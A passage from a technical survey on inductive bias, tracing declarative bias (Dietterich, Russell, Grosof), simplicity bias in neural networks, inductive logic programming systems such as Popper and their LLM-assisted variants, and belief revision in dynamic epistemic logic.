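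Dietterich also conjectured that no single set of axioms can capture a bias about the syntax of hypotheses, such as "fewest disjuncts". Benjamin Grosof gave an exception for finite hypothesis languages. If there are only 28 conjunctions, one long sentence can list them all: either the post room accepts exactly the sealed parcels, or it accepts exactly the sealed and addressed ones, and so on.

Grosof's sentence works for a restriction, but AQ11 has a preference. For preferences, the monotonicity of deduction gives a short argument in Dietterich's favour. Suppose some fixed $B$ turned AQ11's answers into deductions. Together with the three objects, $B$ would entail that the small blue square isn't pretty. Now AQ11 is given a fourth object, a small blue circle, which is pretty. No single conjunction fits all four objects. If AQ11 breaks ties between two-part rules by choosing the one with the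 fewest conditions, it switches to "red or small" and classifies the small blue square as pretty. But adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so $B$ and the four objects still entail that the square isn't pretty. They therefore entail both answers, so the fourth object has refuted $B$.

Since a contradiction entails everything, $B$ still satisfies Mitchell's formula, but only trivially. The same happens with any learner that changes its prediction about a case it hasn't seen. The conjunctive robot avoids this by making no prediction until all the surviving hypotheses agree. It has to retract a prediction only if the data have ruled out every conjunction, in which case they really have refuted its $B$.

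One solution is to make the conclusions probabilistic, as Carnap did. "Given three objects, the square is probably not pretty" and "given four objects, the square probably is pretty" don't contradict each other, so one fixed set of weights can entail both. Another is to use a non-monotonic logic, in which later information may cancel a conclusion. Dietterich compared AQ11's inductive leap with McCarthy's circumscription, a method of this kind. The rule about the wet road becomes "if it rains and nothing is abnormal, the road is wet". Circumscription then adds the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the premises allow. From "it is raining" we conclude that the road is wet. If we add that the road has a roof and that a roof counts as abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows.

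Circumscription can do this because the assumption it adds depends on all the premises. In Mitchell's notation, $B$ changes whenever $D$ does. AQ11's preference has the same form, since it requires that no rule with fewer disjuncts fit the examples seen so far. But circumscription minimises the set of things to which a predicate applies, and replacing the premises with equivalent ones doesn't change that set. AQ11 minimises the length of a formula. If its language had a single word for "red or small", the rule "red or small" would have only one disjunct and would compete with "red" from the start. This is probably the best reason to take Dietterich's conjecture seriously. A theory's axioms describe the world, but "fewest disjuncts" describes sentences, so what it implies about the world depends on which words the language has.

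### One Italian's language and his first name

Stuart Russell, then a student at Stanford, worked with Todd Davies and later with Grosof on the opposite programme, which aimed to derive the bias from things the learner has reason to believe. In *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, published in the same year as Dietterich's paper, Russell complained that nobody had spelled out or justified the factual content of the restrictions used in version spaces. He also pointed out that the method ignores how many examples confirm a hypothesis.

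His main example is a traveller who meets her first Italian. When she hears him speak Italian, she concludes at once that all Italians speak Italian, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each generalisation has one instance in its favour and none against it. She accepts only the first because she knows that people in other countries mostly share a language with their compatriots but not a first name.

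Russell and Davies called the relevant kind of background knowledge a determination. "Nationality determines language" means that any two people with the same nationality speak the same language:

$$\forall w, x, y, z \; [\mathit{Nat}(x, w) \wedge \mathit{Nat}(y, w) \wedge \mathit{Lang}(y, z) \rightarrow \mathit{Lang}(x, z)]$$

Substituting Giuseppe for $y$, Italy for $w$ and Italian for $z$ gives the conclusion that anyone who is Italian speaks Italian. The general sentence doesn't mention Italy or Italian, so the traveller could have believed it before her trip, and she still had to meet Giuseppe to find out which language Italians speak. Russell contrasts this with explanation-based generalisation, in which a program uses an example only to pick out a conclusion that its theory already entails. Such a program would need a theory that predicts the whole Italian language from facts about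 Italy.

A determination can do the same for the parcels. Suppose the robot believes that a parcel's seal and address determine whether the post room accepts it. The post room refused a 011, so it will refuse a 010, which differs only in insurance. It refused a 101, so it will refuse a 100. The robot can't derive anything about 000 or 001, because it has never seen a parcel with neither a seal nor an address. This $B$ gives two predictions, whereas "the rule is a conjunction" gave four, but it is weaker and easier to believe, since it holds for any rule that ignores insurance.

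It is too easy to make an inference deductive if any premise is allowed, since one can always add "if this Italian is called Giuseppe, they all are". Russell therefore required the background regularity to have external evidence, meaning positive instances, preferably many, that aren't instances of the generalisation it supports. "Nationality determines language" meets this requirement because there are French people who speak French and Germans who speak German. The premise about Giuseppe has no instances outside Italy. Russell's own example of a failure is the belief that all cars in Japan keep to the same side of the road. Given that belief, one car is enough to show which side it is, but only cars in Japan can confirm the belief. We believe it because of a wider regularity about countries, which does have instances outside Japan.

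Russell and Grosof then treated the choice of a hypothesis language as a belief. *Declarative Bias* (1990) describes a proof that committing to a hypothesis space is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence. In the companion paper, *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias*, learning has two stages: the system derives a suitable bias from its background knowledge, then deduces the concept from that bias and the examples. In *A Declarative Approach to Bias in Concept Learning* (1987), Russell and Grosof worked through a real case, the chemistry program Meta-DENDRAL. They wrote its language for describing molecules as a set of determinations and derived them from basic chemistry. They also stated biases as defaults, so that a system could give up an assumption such as "the rule is a conjunction" when the data contradict it, and adopt another. Grosof and Russell later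 extended the method, in *Declarative Bias for Structural Domains*, to concepts that depend on how an object's parts are related.

Background knowledge can greatly reduce the number of hypotheses. With $n$ yes/no features there are $2^{2^n}$ concepts, an exponential of an exponential. Russell (1988) showed in *Tree-Structured Bias* that a bias derived through a tree of determinations can bring this down to a single exponential. Suppose five features determine the answer through a tree in which each step combines two items into one yes/no result. The tree has four steps, and there are 16 ways to combine two yes/no items, so it allows at most $16^4 = 65{,}536$ concepts, compared with about 4.3 billion without it. A robot that knew the tree could learn from far fewer parcels, even if it didn't know how any of the steps combines its items.

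### What supports the regularities?

The traveller believes that nationality determines language because she has seen it hold in France, Germany and elsewhere. When she extends it to Italy, she makes an induction from observed countries to an unobserved one. A wider regularity may support her belief, say that people who live together tend to share whatever they need for dealing with each other, but that regularity also needs support. Russell accepted that the chain has to end. He wrote that higher-level regularities "push back" the point at which we must rely on a "naked principle of enumerative induction", which infers from many instances of a rule, and no exceptions, that the rule holds. He mentions that the philosophers Quine and Ullian suggested that, for human beings, we may be able to push this point back so far that evolution did the first inductions.

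So the programme doesn't answer Hume, but it does improve the evidence. The traveller's conclusion about Italians would otherwise rest on one instance, but the determination lets it rest on everyone whose nationality and language she has ever noticed. She can also discover that the determination is wrong, for example by visiting Switzerland, where people of the same nationality speak different languages.

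Once her record includes one Swiss who speaks only German and another who speaks only French, it contradicts "nationality determines language". Her premises are then inconsistent, so they entail every sentence, including that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She ought to believe that nationality mostly determines language, but classical deduction can't use "mostly". Russell listed regularities with exceptions among the problems for future work, and the defaults in his later work with Grosof address part of this problem.

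Russell also used a weaker kind of regularity, the extended determination, for cases where one instance isn't enough. Under an extended determination, roughly, whenever $n$ examples of a kind agree on some property, the whole kind has it. "All sapphires are blue" and "all rubies are red" are past successes of this pattern for jewels and colours, and they support concluding from $n$ green emeralds that all emeralds are green. Diamonds don't count against the pattern, because they come in several colours and $n$ of them are unlikely to agree. Russell thought this also disposed of "grue", because inductions with similar predicates whose dates have already passed would have failed. That answer works only if the learner's vocabulary includes the predicates with past dates. If the only odd colour words in its language have future dates, no induction using them has failed yet.

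The search for kinds of regularity also relied on human judgement. Russell wrote a program that worked backwards from a generalisation to the sets of premises from which it could be derived. The simplest rule could be derived from 20 sets of premises, and each of those from about 350 others. Many of these sets matched no plausible regularity in the actual world, but a machine with limited experience could hardly recognise this, so Russell chose which branches the program should follow. He hoped to replace his own judgement with CYC, a large database of common-sense knowledge, which people also had to write.

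The regress is not vicious, because different inferences can rest on different assumptions, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald said of induction in general. A robot that has worked with twenty post rooms, for example, has good evidence about the twenty-first. But the regress does show that writing down the assumptions doesn't turn learning wholly into deduction, since at every level the deduction starts from a premise that someone either reached by induction or simply assumed.

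### Could a neural network's bias serve as $B$?

A neural network's bias arises from its architecture and training procedure. Nobody derives it from background knowledge, and researchers try to find out afterwards what it is. To serve as $B$, the bias would have to be a statement about the world that, together with the training data, entails the network's answers.

For some learners, statistics offers a deduction that needs no assumption about the target. Suppose parcels have ten yes/no features and arrive at random from a fixed source. A standard calculation shows that, after 140 parcels, we can be 95% sure that every conjunction that fits them all is wrong about at most 10% of future parcels. This holds even if the post room's rule isn't a conjunction, although the robot may then find that no conjunction fits. The number is low because there are only about 59,000 conjunctions. For a robot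 that considers every possible concept, the same calculation requires over 7,100 parcels, although there are only 1,024 kinds. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, defend this classical use of simplicity. Simplicity here means that the class of hypotheses is small, and one can prove, without assuming that the world is simple, that this limits the gap between errors in training and errors on new cases.

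Modern networks fall outside the theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones. Standard networks still fit the labels almost perfectly, but they failed on new images because there was no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images. The assumption "the target is a function this network can represent" is therefore almost useless as $B$, just as it was for the robot that could express all 256 concepts. The network's bias has to be a preference among the functions that fit. Most researchers describe it as a preference for simple functions, but they disagree about what "simple" means.

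The best-understood version is a preference for small weights. For linear models with at least as many weights as examples, the usual training method, started from zero, provably converges to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Suppose postage depends linearly on mass and length, and a parcel of 1 kg and 1 m cost €2. The smallest weights that fit are €1 per kilogram and €1 per metre, so the model predicts €3 for a parcel of 2 kg and 1 m. If we measure length in decimetres instead, the same method gives about €0.02 per kilogram and €0.20 per decimetre, and predicts about €2.02 for the same parcel. A second example can also change either prediction, so by the argument about AQ11, no fixed classical $B$ can, together with the examples, entail this learner's predictions. The predictions do follow from the statement "the true prices are the smallest that fit the examples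 so far, in these units", but no one would believe that about postage.

For Boolean functions, some researchers use degree. If we write a function as a polynomial in features that are 0 or 1, its degree is the largest number of different features multiplied together in any term. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) cites evidence that many kinds of network favour low-degree functions, and its own theory explicitly assumes this. In the parcel example, "sealed and addressed" is the product of two features, so it has degree 2, and no function of lower degree fits the four examples. If $B$ is "the rule has degree at most 2", it reduces the sixteen surviving concepts to four. The conjunction is one of them, but so is "the seal and the address match", and the four disagree about every unseen kind of parcel. This $B$ is an exact statement about the world that data could refute, but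 here it entails no predictions. Something other than a preference for low degree must determine which of the four a network learns.

Others measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function, its Kolmogorov complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small already very strongly favors functions with short programs. It also cites a 2025 proof that links the complexity of certain two-layer networks to that of formulas made of conjunctions joined by "or". AQ11 worked with such formulas, so the comparison with "fewest disjuncts" is quite close, at least for those networks. This measure has the old difficulty too, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so we couldn't use it to derive the network's answers.

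A prior is a set of weights on functions, fixed before training. It would avoid the trouble with monotonicity for the same reason that Carnap's weights do. Mingard and colleagues treat networks in this way. If someone could write down a network's prior, the network's predictions would follow from the prior and the data by the rules of probability, at least if training approximates those rules. But we would still need a reason to think the prior suits the problem, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that current explanations don't give one. They know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity with success on new cases the way the classical theorem does for classes. In their view, calling a substantial assumption "simplicity" makes it look like a familiar principle of method.

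They consider several ways to supply the reason. One could assume that the world is simple, but they find such a general assumption hard to believe. Another possibility is that the people who collect and standardise data leave simple patterns for a network to find. One could also look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images, arguing that photographs have specific statistical regularities, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. This last approach is closest to what Russell wanted, because it makes a claim about a domain that one can check without training a network.

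The evidence favours the local approach. Teney and colleagues (2025), whom Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss, found that a common type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The answer varies even among image tasks, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tries to separate by the role a preference for simplicity plays in them. For language models, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports that there are far too many exceptions (similar inputs with different labels) and that these make it difficult and resource-intensive to bring the models into line with sound reasoning.

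People can already write down one premise for a large network, that its answers on cases from a given source are right about 97% of the time, or whatever figure a test gives. The evidence for this premise comes from cases the network didn't see in training. Together with the network's answer for a new case, the premise gives a probability that the answer is right. It doesn't explain why the network succeeds, and it applies only while new cases come from the same source as the test cases.

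## How do programs that learn logical rules make the inductive step?

A neural network's bias is hard to write down partly because each of its hypotheses is a set of millions of numbers. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the background knowledge, examples and hypotheses are all logical facts and rules, and a Prolog interpreter can check which examples follow from a hypothesis and the background knowledge. ILP is therefore probably the best candidate for learning inside logic. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, credit Stephen Muggleton with founding the field in 1991.

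ILP has been used successfully in science. In 1992, King and colleagues used an ILP system to learn rules about which of two drugs is more active, given facts about their chemical structure. The Robot Scientist later used ILP to propose hypotheses about yeast genes, then planned and ran the experiments to test them. Cropper and Dumančić call it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

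### Two rules for grandparents

An ILP task has three parts: background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$. The learner looks for a hypothesis $H$ such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-.$$

The first condition is the one Belle gave for learning from examples, and the second makes use of negative examples.

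Suppose $B$ describes two families. Ann is a parent of Bob, who is a parent of Cal. Eve is a parent of Fred, who is a parent of Gil. Ann and Eve are women and the others are men. The positive examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cal and that Eve is a grandparent of Gil. The only negative example is that Ann is a grandparent of Gil. We want the program to find this rule:

$$\mathit{grandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \mathit{parent}(X, Z),\ \mathit{parent}(Z, Y)$$

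In words, $X$ is a grandparent of $Y$ if $X$ is a parent of some $Z$ who is a parent of $Y$. This rule fits all three examples, but so does the grandmother rule, which adds the condition $\mathit{female}(X)$. Suppose that in a third family Hal is the father of Ida, and Ida is the mother of Jo. Hal is Jo's grandparent under the first rule but not under the grandmother rule, since ILP usually treats whatever a program doesn't entail as false. The examples include no grandfathers, so they can't show which rule is correct.

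### Plotkin's cautious generalisation

Gordon Plotkin's work of 1971 on the least general generalisation has influenced nearly all of ILP. To apply it here, we write each positive example as a rule, with the facts about the people involved as its conditions:

$$\mathit{grandparent}(ann, cal) \leftarrow \mathit{parent}(ann, bob),\ \mathit{parent}(bob, cal),\ \mathit{female}(ann)$$
$$\mathit{grandparent}(eve, gil) \leftarrow \mathit{parent}(eve, fred),\ \mathit{parent}(fred, gil),\ \mathit{female}(eve)$$

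We put a variable wherever the two rules differ, and we use the same variable each time the same pair of names comes up. Ann and Eve become $X$, Bob and Fred become $Z$, and Cal and Gil become $Y$. (The full method also pairs the first *parent* condition of one rule with the second of the other, but the extra conditions this produces are redundant here.) The result is the grandmother rule.

This procedure involves no guessing, and we can prove that no more specific rule in the same language covers both examples. The resulting rule still goes beyond the data, because it covers every grandmother in every family. It excludes Hal because the method keeps everything the examples have in common. If we add Hal and Jo as a third positive example, the condition *female* disappears. So the method is biased toward specific rules, and the data don't entail that bias.

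### Popper's loop

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes a system called Popper. It generates a program, tests it, and uses each failure to rule out many other programs at once.

The user first declares which relations may appear in a rule's conclusion (here *grandparent*) and which may appear in its conditions (here *parent* and *female*). The user also limits the number of variables, conditions and rules. All arguments must be variables, so a hypothesis can't mention Ann or Cal and therefore can't simply repeat the positive examples. For limits of four variables, three conditions per rule and two rules, Cropper and Morel's formula gives an upper bound of about 3.9 billion programs.

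Popper tries the shortest programs first, measuring length in literals (the conclusion counts as one and each condition as another). Suppose its first proposal is

$$\mathit{grandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \mathit{parent}(X, Y).$$

Prolog can't derive either positive example from this rule, because Ann isn't a parent of Cal and Eve isn't a parent of Gil. The rule is too specific, so Popper discards it along with its specialisations, which are stricter versions such as "mothers are grandparents". Anything that follows from a stricter version also follows from the original, so neither example can follow from a stricter version.

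Suppose the next proposal is

$$\mathit{grandparent}(X, Y) \leftarrow \mathit{parent}(X, Z),\ \mathit{parent}(W, Y).$$

Under this rule, anyone who has a child is a grandparent of anyone who has a parent. It covers both positive examples, but it also makes Ann a grandparent of Gil. The rule is too general, so Popper discards its generalisations, including every program that keeps this rule and adds others. Entailment is monotonic, so adding rules cannot remove the false conclusion about Ann and Gil.

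Both kinds of pruning rest on the same fact. If $H'$ is a generalisation of $H$, then $H'$ entails $H$, and therefore

$$\text{if } B \cup H \models e, \text{ then } B \cup H' \models e.$$

$H'$ covers every negative example that $H$ covers, and $H$ misses every positive example that $H'$ misses.

The specialisations of the second proposal remain, and one of them is the grandparent rule we want. We get it by replacing $W$ with $Z$, so that the child of $X$ and the parent of $Y$ have to be the same person. Popper proposes this rule, tests it against the three examples, and stops because it fits them all.

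Popper recognises generalisations using subsumption, a test that Plotkin also worked on. One rule subsumes another if some substitution for its variables turns it into part or all of the other, as replacing $W$ with $Z$ did here. Subsumption guarantees entailment, but a rule can also entail rules it doesn't subsume, so Popper sometimes tests a program it could have excluded. Popper uses subsumption anyway because a program can always check it, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether one rule entails another.

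### Where deduction stops

Cropper and Morel named the system after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. They say it deduces which hypotheses cannot be true. That is accurate for the two kinds of pruning above if the examples and background facts are correct. Testing is also deduction, except that Popper has to stop programs that run too long. In one experiment, it counted a program as failing if it took more than a tenth of a second on an example.

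Popper's third kind of pruning can discard programs that fit the examples. One such program has two rules, "a parent is a grandparent" and "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". It fits all three examples, since the only negative example concerns Ann and Gil, and she is neither his parent nor his grandparent. Popper still discards it, because the first rule covers no positive example and deleting that rule leaves a shorter program that also fits. Cropper and Morel acknowledge that this constraint removes programs that fit, and they prove only that it never removes a shortest one. The pruning is therefore deduced from the preference for short programs, since the data don't refute the program it removes.

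They also prove that Popper returns a shortest program that fits, if the permitted language contains any program that fits and every program in the language halts. The proof doesn't show that the program is right about Hal. Popper classifies him as a grandparent because the grandparent rule has three literals and the grandmother rule has four. Cropper and Morel write only that better generalisation is the "claimed advantage" of the shortest programs.

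The number of literals in a rule, like the number of disjuncts in AQ11, depends on the vocabulary. If the user declares the relation *mother* as well, "a mother of a parent is a grandparent" also has three literals and fits all three examples, so the program can't use length to choose between it and the grandparent rule.

Ties like this come up in robotics. In an example from *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone objects, "Not there." The objection could mean that drinks should stay away from laptops or from edges. If the laptop is then moved to the middle of the table, only the rule about edges still forbids the original spot. CRAFT keeps both possibilities open by assigning weights to about 1,800 rules from a hand-written grammar and adjusting them after each yes or no. It then combines the result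 with a memory of similar situations and a third learner for requirements outside the grammar. The combination did better than a memory of corrections alone, though only in simulations with simulated feedback. Here the inductive step lies in the grammar and the initial weights, much as it did for Carnap.

### Learning list programs from twenty examples

In Cropper and Morel's hardest experiment, Popper had to learn ten small programs that process lists, such as ones that find the last element, compute the length or check whether a list is sorted. Many of them need recursion, where a rule refers to itself. For instance, the last element of a long list is the last element of what remains after removing the first. For each task, Popper received ten positive and ten negative examples, with lists of up to 50 numbers. The test used 2,000 new examples, half of them positive, so guessing would score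 50%. Popper scored 100% on eight tasks, 99% on one and 98% on the other.

Popper solved all ten tasks, each within about 36 seconds. A version that discarded only the program it had just tested solved four within the five-minute limit. When the task was to learn a program that checks that all numbers in a list are even, pruning cut the learning time from 159 seconds to 4.

Twenty examples entail nothing about 2,000 others, so entailment can't explain the high accuracy. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the vocabulary people gave Popper, which included relations such as "first element", "rest of the list" and "even". With these relations, each of the ten tasks has a solution of at most two short rules, so the preference for short programs suits them.

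In another of their experiments, the examples narrow down the solution much more. From 200 positive and 200 negative examples, Popper had to learn which buttons a player must press to win. Cropper and Morel included negative examples in which the player pressed all but one of the required buttons, which guaranteed that only one solution was correct. Elimination alone can find such a solution, as it did for the parcel robot, where only one conjunction survived.

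### One mislabelled grandfather

The 2020 version of Popper accepts only rules that fit every example. Suppose our record grows to include dozens of varied, correct examples like the first three, but a clerk makes one error and lists Hal and Jo as a negative example. The grandparent rule now covers a negative example, so Popper rejects it. The grandmother rule still fits every example, so Popper returns it, even though it excludes every grandfather.

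Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, stopped requiring a perfect fit and let a program make some errors in exchange for being smaller. Their system, MaxSynth, follows the minimal description length (MDL) principle, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the rules and the errors. According to *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), MaxSynth minimises the size of the program plus the number of false positives and false negatives.

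With the clerk's error in the record, the grandparent rule has a penalty of $3 + 1 = 4$, and the grandmother rule has a penalty of $4 + 0 = 4$. If the record also contains a correctly listed grandfather, the grandmother rule misses him and its penalty rises to 5, so the grandparent rule wins. If a second grandfather appears among the negative examples instead, the grandparent rule's penalty rises to 5 and the grandmother rule wins. Evidence can now outweigh an error, but only because someone chose to penalize an extra condition as much as a misclassified example.

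Hocquette and colleagues tested the method on drug design, game playing and program synthesis. They report that it can predict more accurately than existing systems and copes with "moderate amounts of noise". A more recent method, in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), is explicitly biased towards more general programs. It also lets the user state in advance how much noise to expect, based for example on how reliable the clerk is.

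### Gradient descent over rules

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) dealt with noise by training a rule learner the way a neural network is trained. Each candidate rule has a weight, and statements have truth values anywhere between 0 and 1.

In a simplified version, suppose the only candidates are "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" and "a parent is a grandparent", each with weight 1/2. Given the facts about Ann's family, only the first rule implies that she is a grandparent of Cal, so that statement gets the value 1/2 instead of the correct value, 1. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weight of the first rule rises towards 1, and at the end one can read off that rule as the result. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes this as differentiable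 deduction, which computes truth values from the weighted rules, combined with a continuous form of induction, in which the gradient changes the weights.

A mislabelled example increases the error of a good rule, but it can't eliminate the rule as it can in Popper. The choice between rules that fit equally well also differs. Suppose the grandmother rule is a third candidate. It agrees with the grandparent rule on all three original examples, so the error depends only on the sum of their weights. Training pushes that sum towards 1, but the data don't determine how it is divided between the two rules. With softmax, the usual way of making weights add up to 1, the rule that starts with the larger weight increases its lead. The conclusion about Hal could then depend on the random numbers that training started from.

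The user of this system still has to choose the language. Cropper and Morel note that the system needs templates for the form of the rules and that its background knowledge must be a finite set of facts, so it can't define a relation over lists of every length. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replace the templates with attention, a neural network mechanism that learns which inputs to give weight to. They report that their system tolerates moderate label noise and recovers correct rules more reliably than earlier differentiable learners.

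### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Since 2025, several systems have combined rule learning with large language models. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's loop but replaces the solver that proposes programs with a language model. The model receives the background knowledge, all the examples and the declared relations, and writes three candidate programs. Prolog tests each one. If none fits, the model receives a description of the failure, with some of the examples the best candidate got wrong, and tries again.

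They ran this on 30 noise-free tasks from Popper's own benchmark suite, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three models and Popper solved all 30 tasks, but "solved" means only that the program fits the examples given, so these results don't measure accuracy on new cases. The models needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper. Popper was still faster, at 82 seconds per task against 334 to 1,632 for the models, because each of its rounds takes much less time.

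A model could have guessed the rules from relation names such as "parent" and "grandparent" without using the data, so Benterki and colleagues repeated the tasks with meaningless names. The models still solved all of them, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. This is good evidence that the models don't need the names, but weaker evidence that they work everything out from the examples, because the tasks are public and, as Benterki and colleagues acknowledge, the training data may include material on ILP.

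One of their tasks shows what the models add. The task was to learn, from positive examples alone, the rules of Andersen's analysis, which works out which memory locations a program's pointers may refer to. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules on its first attempt. Popper found a program that also fits the examples but relies on coincidences in the data, and Benterki and colleagues say it would fail on larger inputs. Since both programs fit, the examples could not have shown Gemini that its rules were better. Its advantage must have come from training, most plausibly from descriptions of the analysis or something close to it.

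Preferring short programs can also lead to errors, as it did on the same task. ALBI prompts the model to shorten any program that works, and in doing so GPT 5.4 Pro turned a correct rule into an incorrect one. The incorrect rule passed the test because there were no negative examples to exclude rules that are too general.

In Popper, the declared relations and limits are an explicit part of the inductive bias that anyone can read. The language models sometimes used undeclared relations, such as Prolog's built-in test for whether two things are different. ALBI is also not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. Prolog still checks every candidate exactly, but the model's bias toward proposing one candidate rather than another is as hard to write down as any other neural network's bias.

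Other combinations divide the work differently. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* uses a language model to supply the vocabulary, which experts used to write, and a rule learner to do the search. *SLR* (2025) generates reasoning tasks for language models and checks their proposed rules by running them in Prolog. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn a table of how relations combine, then uses the table to check the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. For family relations, the table could record that a parent of a parent is a grandparent.

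### Is this learning inside logic?

There is a good case that this learning is done inside logic. In Popper, even the search is a logical problem. The solver works on a description of all permitted programs, and each time a program fails, Popper adds a formula to that description. The limit on program length is also a formula. Facts and learned rules are in the same language, so the system can add a learned rule to $B$ and use it in learning others.

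The opposing view is that logic supplies only the language and the test, while the inductive step comes from elsewhere. Popper's correctness proofs support this view. They show that pruning never removes all of the shortest programs that fit the examples, so a version without pruning would return a program of the same length, given enough time. Deductive pruning makes Popper much faster, but it affects which program is chosen only when there are ties. Otherwise, the choice depends on the declared language and the order of the search. Systems that replace Popper's search with gradient descent or a language model still learn logical rules, and their bias toward some rules over others comes from the starting weights or the language model's training.

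So the opposing view is right about the inductive step, but the language matters more than that view implies. Because Popper's rules contain only variables, whatever it learns about Ann and Cal applies to everyone who stands in the same relations. Like Carnap's equal treatment of individuals, this isn't enough by itself, and Popper also needs its preference for short programs. The variables and this preference together let it generalize from twenty lists to lists of any length.

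Adding learned rules to $B$ also changes which rules the learner prefers next. Without the grandparent rule, "great-grandparent" takes four literals: the conclusion and three steps from parent to child. Using *grandparent* as a condition reduces this to three, so Popper reaches the rule sooner. Cropper and Dumančić describe a system that learned programs for easy text-editing tasks and reused them to solve harder ones. Mistakes in learned rules also carry over to later ones. If the system had stored the grandmother rule under the name *grandparent*, its rule for great-grandparents would leave out anyone whose only link to a great-grandchild runs through a grandfather, even though every conclusion it drew would still follow from its premises.

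## Can a logic describe the act of learning?

A logic might describe exactly how learning changes a system, as when Popper stores a new rule, even though the step from data to rule is inductive. Dynamic epistemic logic, which Bolander turned to, is a family of logics for describing such changes. Its formulas describe what an agent knows or believes now and what it will know or believe after some event.

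### A crate on the shelf

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new building, where the post room accepts letters only, crates only, or both. The robot can look at the shelf of accepted items, but it never sees a refusal. Let $p$ be "the post room accepts letters" and $q$ be "the post room accepts crates". The robot considers three possible worlds, letters-only, crates-only and both, and ranks them by plausibility in that order.

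The robot *knows* a sentence if it is true in every world the robot considers possible, and *believes* a sentence if it is true in the most plausible of those worlds. Logicians write these as $K$ and $B$. At the start, the robot knows $p \vee q$ (the post room accepts at least one of the two), and it believes $p$ and $\neg q$.

Now the robot sees a crate on the shelf. The simplest way to model this is to delete every world in which $q$ is false. This removes the letters-only world, so the crates-only world becomes the most plausible, and the robot believes that the post room doesn't accept letters. The formula for this is $[q]B\neg p$, which means "after the agent learns $q$, it believes $\neg p$".

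We checked that formula by deleting a world and looking at what remained. Reduction axioms make the deletion unnecessary. Each one has a statement about the situation after the update on its left and an equivalent statement with the update operator moved further in, or removed, on its right:

$$[q]r \leftrightarrow (q \rightarrow r) \quad \text{if } r \text{ is a basic fact}$$
$$[q]\neg\varphi \leftrightarrow (q \rightarrow \neg[q]\varphi)$$
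$$[q](\varphi \wedge \psi) \leftrightarrow ([q]\varphi \wedge [q]\psi)$$
$$[q]K\varphi \leftrightarrow (q \rightarrow K[q]\varphi)$$
$$[q]B\varphi \leftrightarrow (q \rightarrow B^{q}[q]\varphi)$$

The condition "$q \rightarrow$" is there because the agent can learn $q$ in this way only if $q$ is true. The conditional belief $B^{q}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in the most plausible of the worlds where $q$ is true.

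To rewrite $[q]B\neg p$, we start with the last axiom, which gives $q \rightarrow B^{q}[q]\neg p$. The first two axioms turn $[q]\neg p$ into $q \rightarrow \neg p$. In the worlds where $q$ is true, that amounts to $\neg p$. The result is

$$[q]B\neg p \leftrightarrow (q \rightarrow B^{q}\neg p).$$

The right-hand side describes only the robot before it saw the crate. It is true because crates-only ranks ahead of both. With one more axiom, for conditional beliefs after an update, we can eliminate the update operator from every formula in the language, however many updates it mentions. Adding the reduction axioms to a complete set of axioms for the language without updates therefore gives a complete set for the whole language.

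We have to move the operator inward step by step because learning a sentence can make it false. If a colleague tells the robot "the post room accepts crates and you don't know it", the sentence is true only until the robot learns it.

The robot reached its new belief by an inductive step, since a crate on the shelf doesn't entail that the post room refuses letters. The ranking supplied that step, so it is the robot's inductive bias. If the ranking had put "crates and letters" ahead of "crates only", the same crate would have led the robot to believe that the post room accepts letters too. The axioms hold for either ranking and give no reason to prefer one.

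### Which revisions lead to the truth?

Deleting worlds is one policy for revising beliefs. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compared it with two others by asking which of them find the truth in the long run:

- *Conditioning* deletes the worlds in which the new observation is false.
- *Lexicographic revision* deletes nothing. It moves all the worlds in which the observation is true ahead of all the others, and keeps the old order within each group.
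- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible of the worlds in which the observation is true to the front, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

Their standard of success is learning in the limit, which Mark Gold formulated in 1967 for learning grammars. The learner receives an endless stream of true observations in which every observable truth eventually appears. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the actual world, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point. A set of worlds is learnable if a single learner succeeds in all of them.

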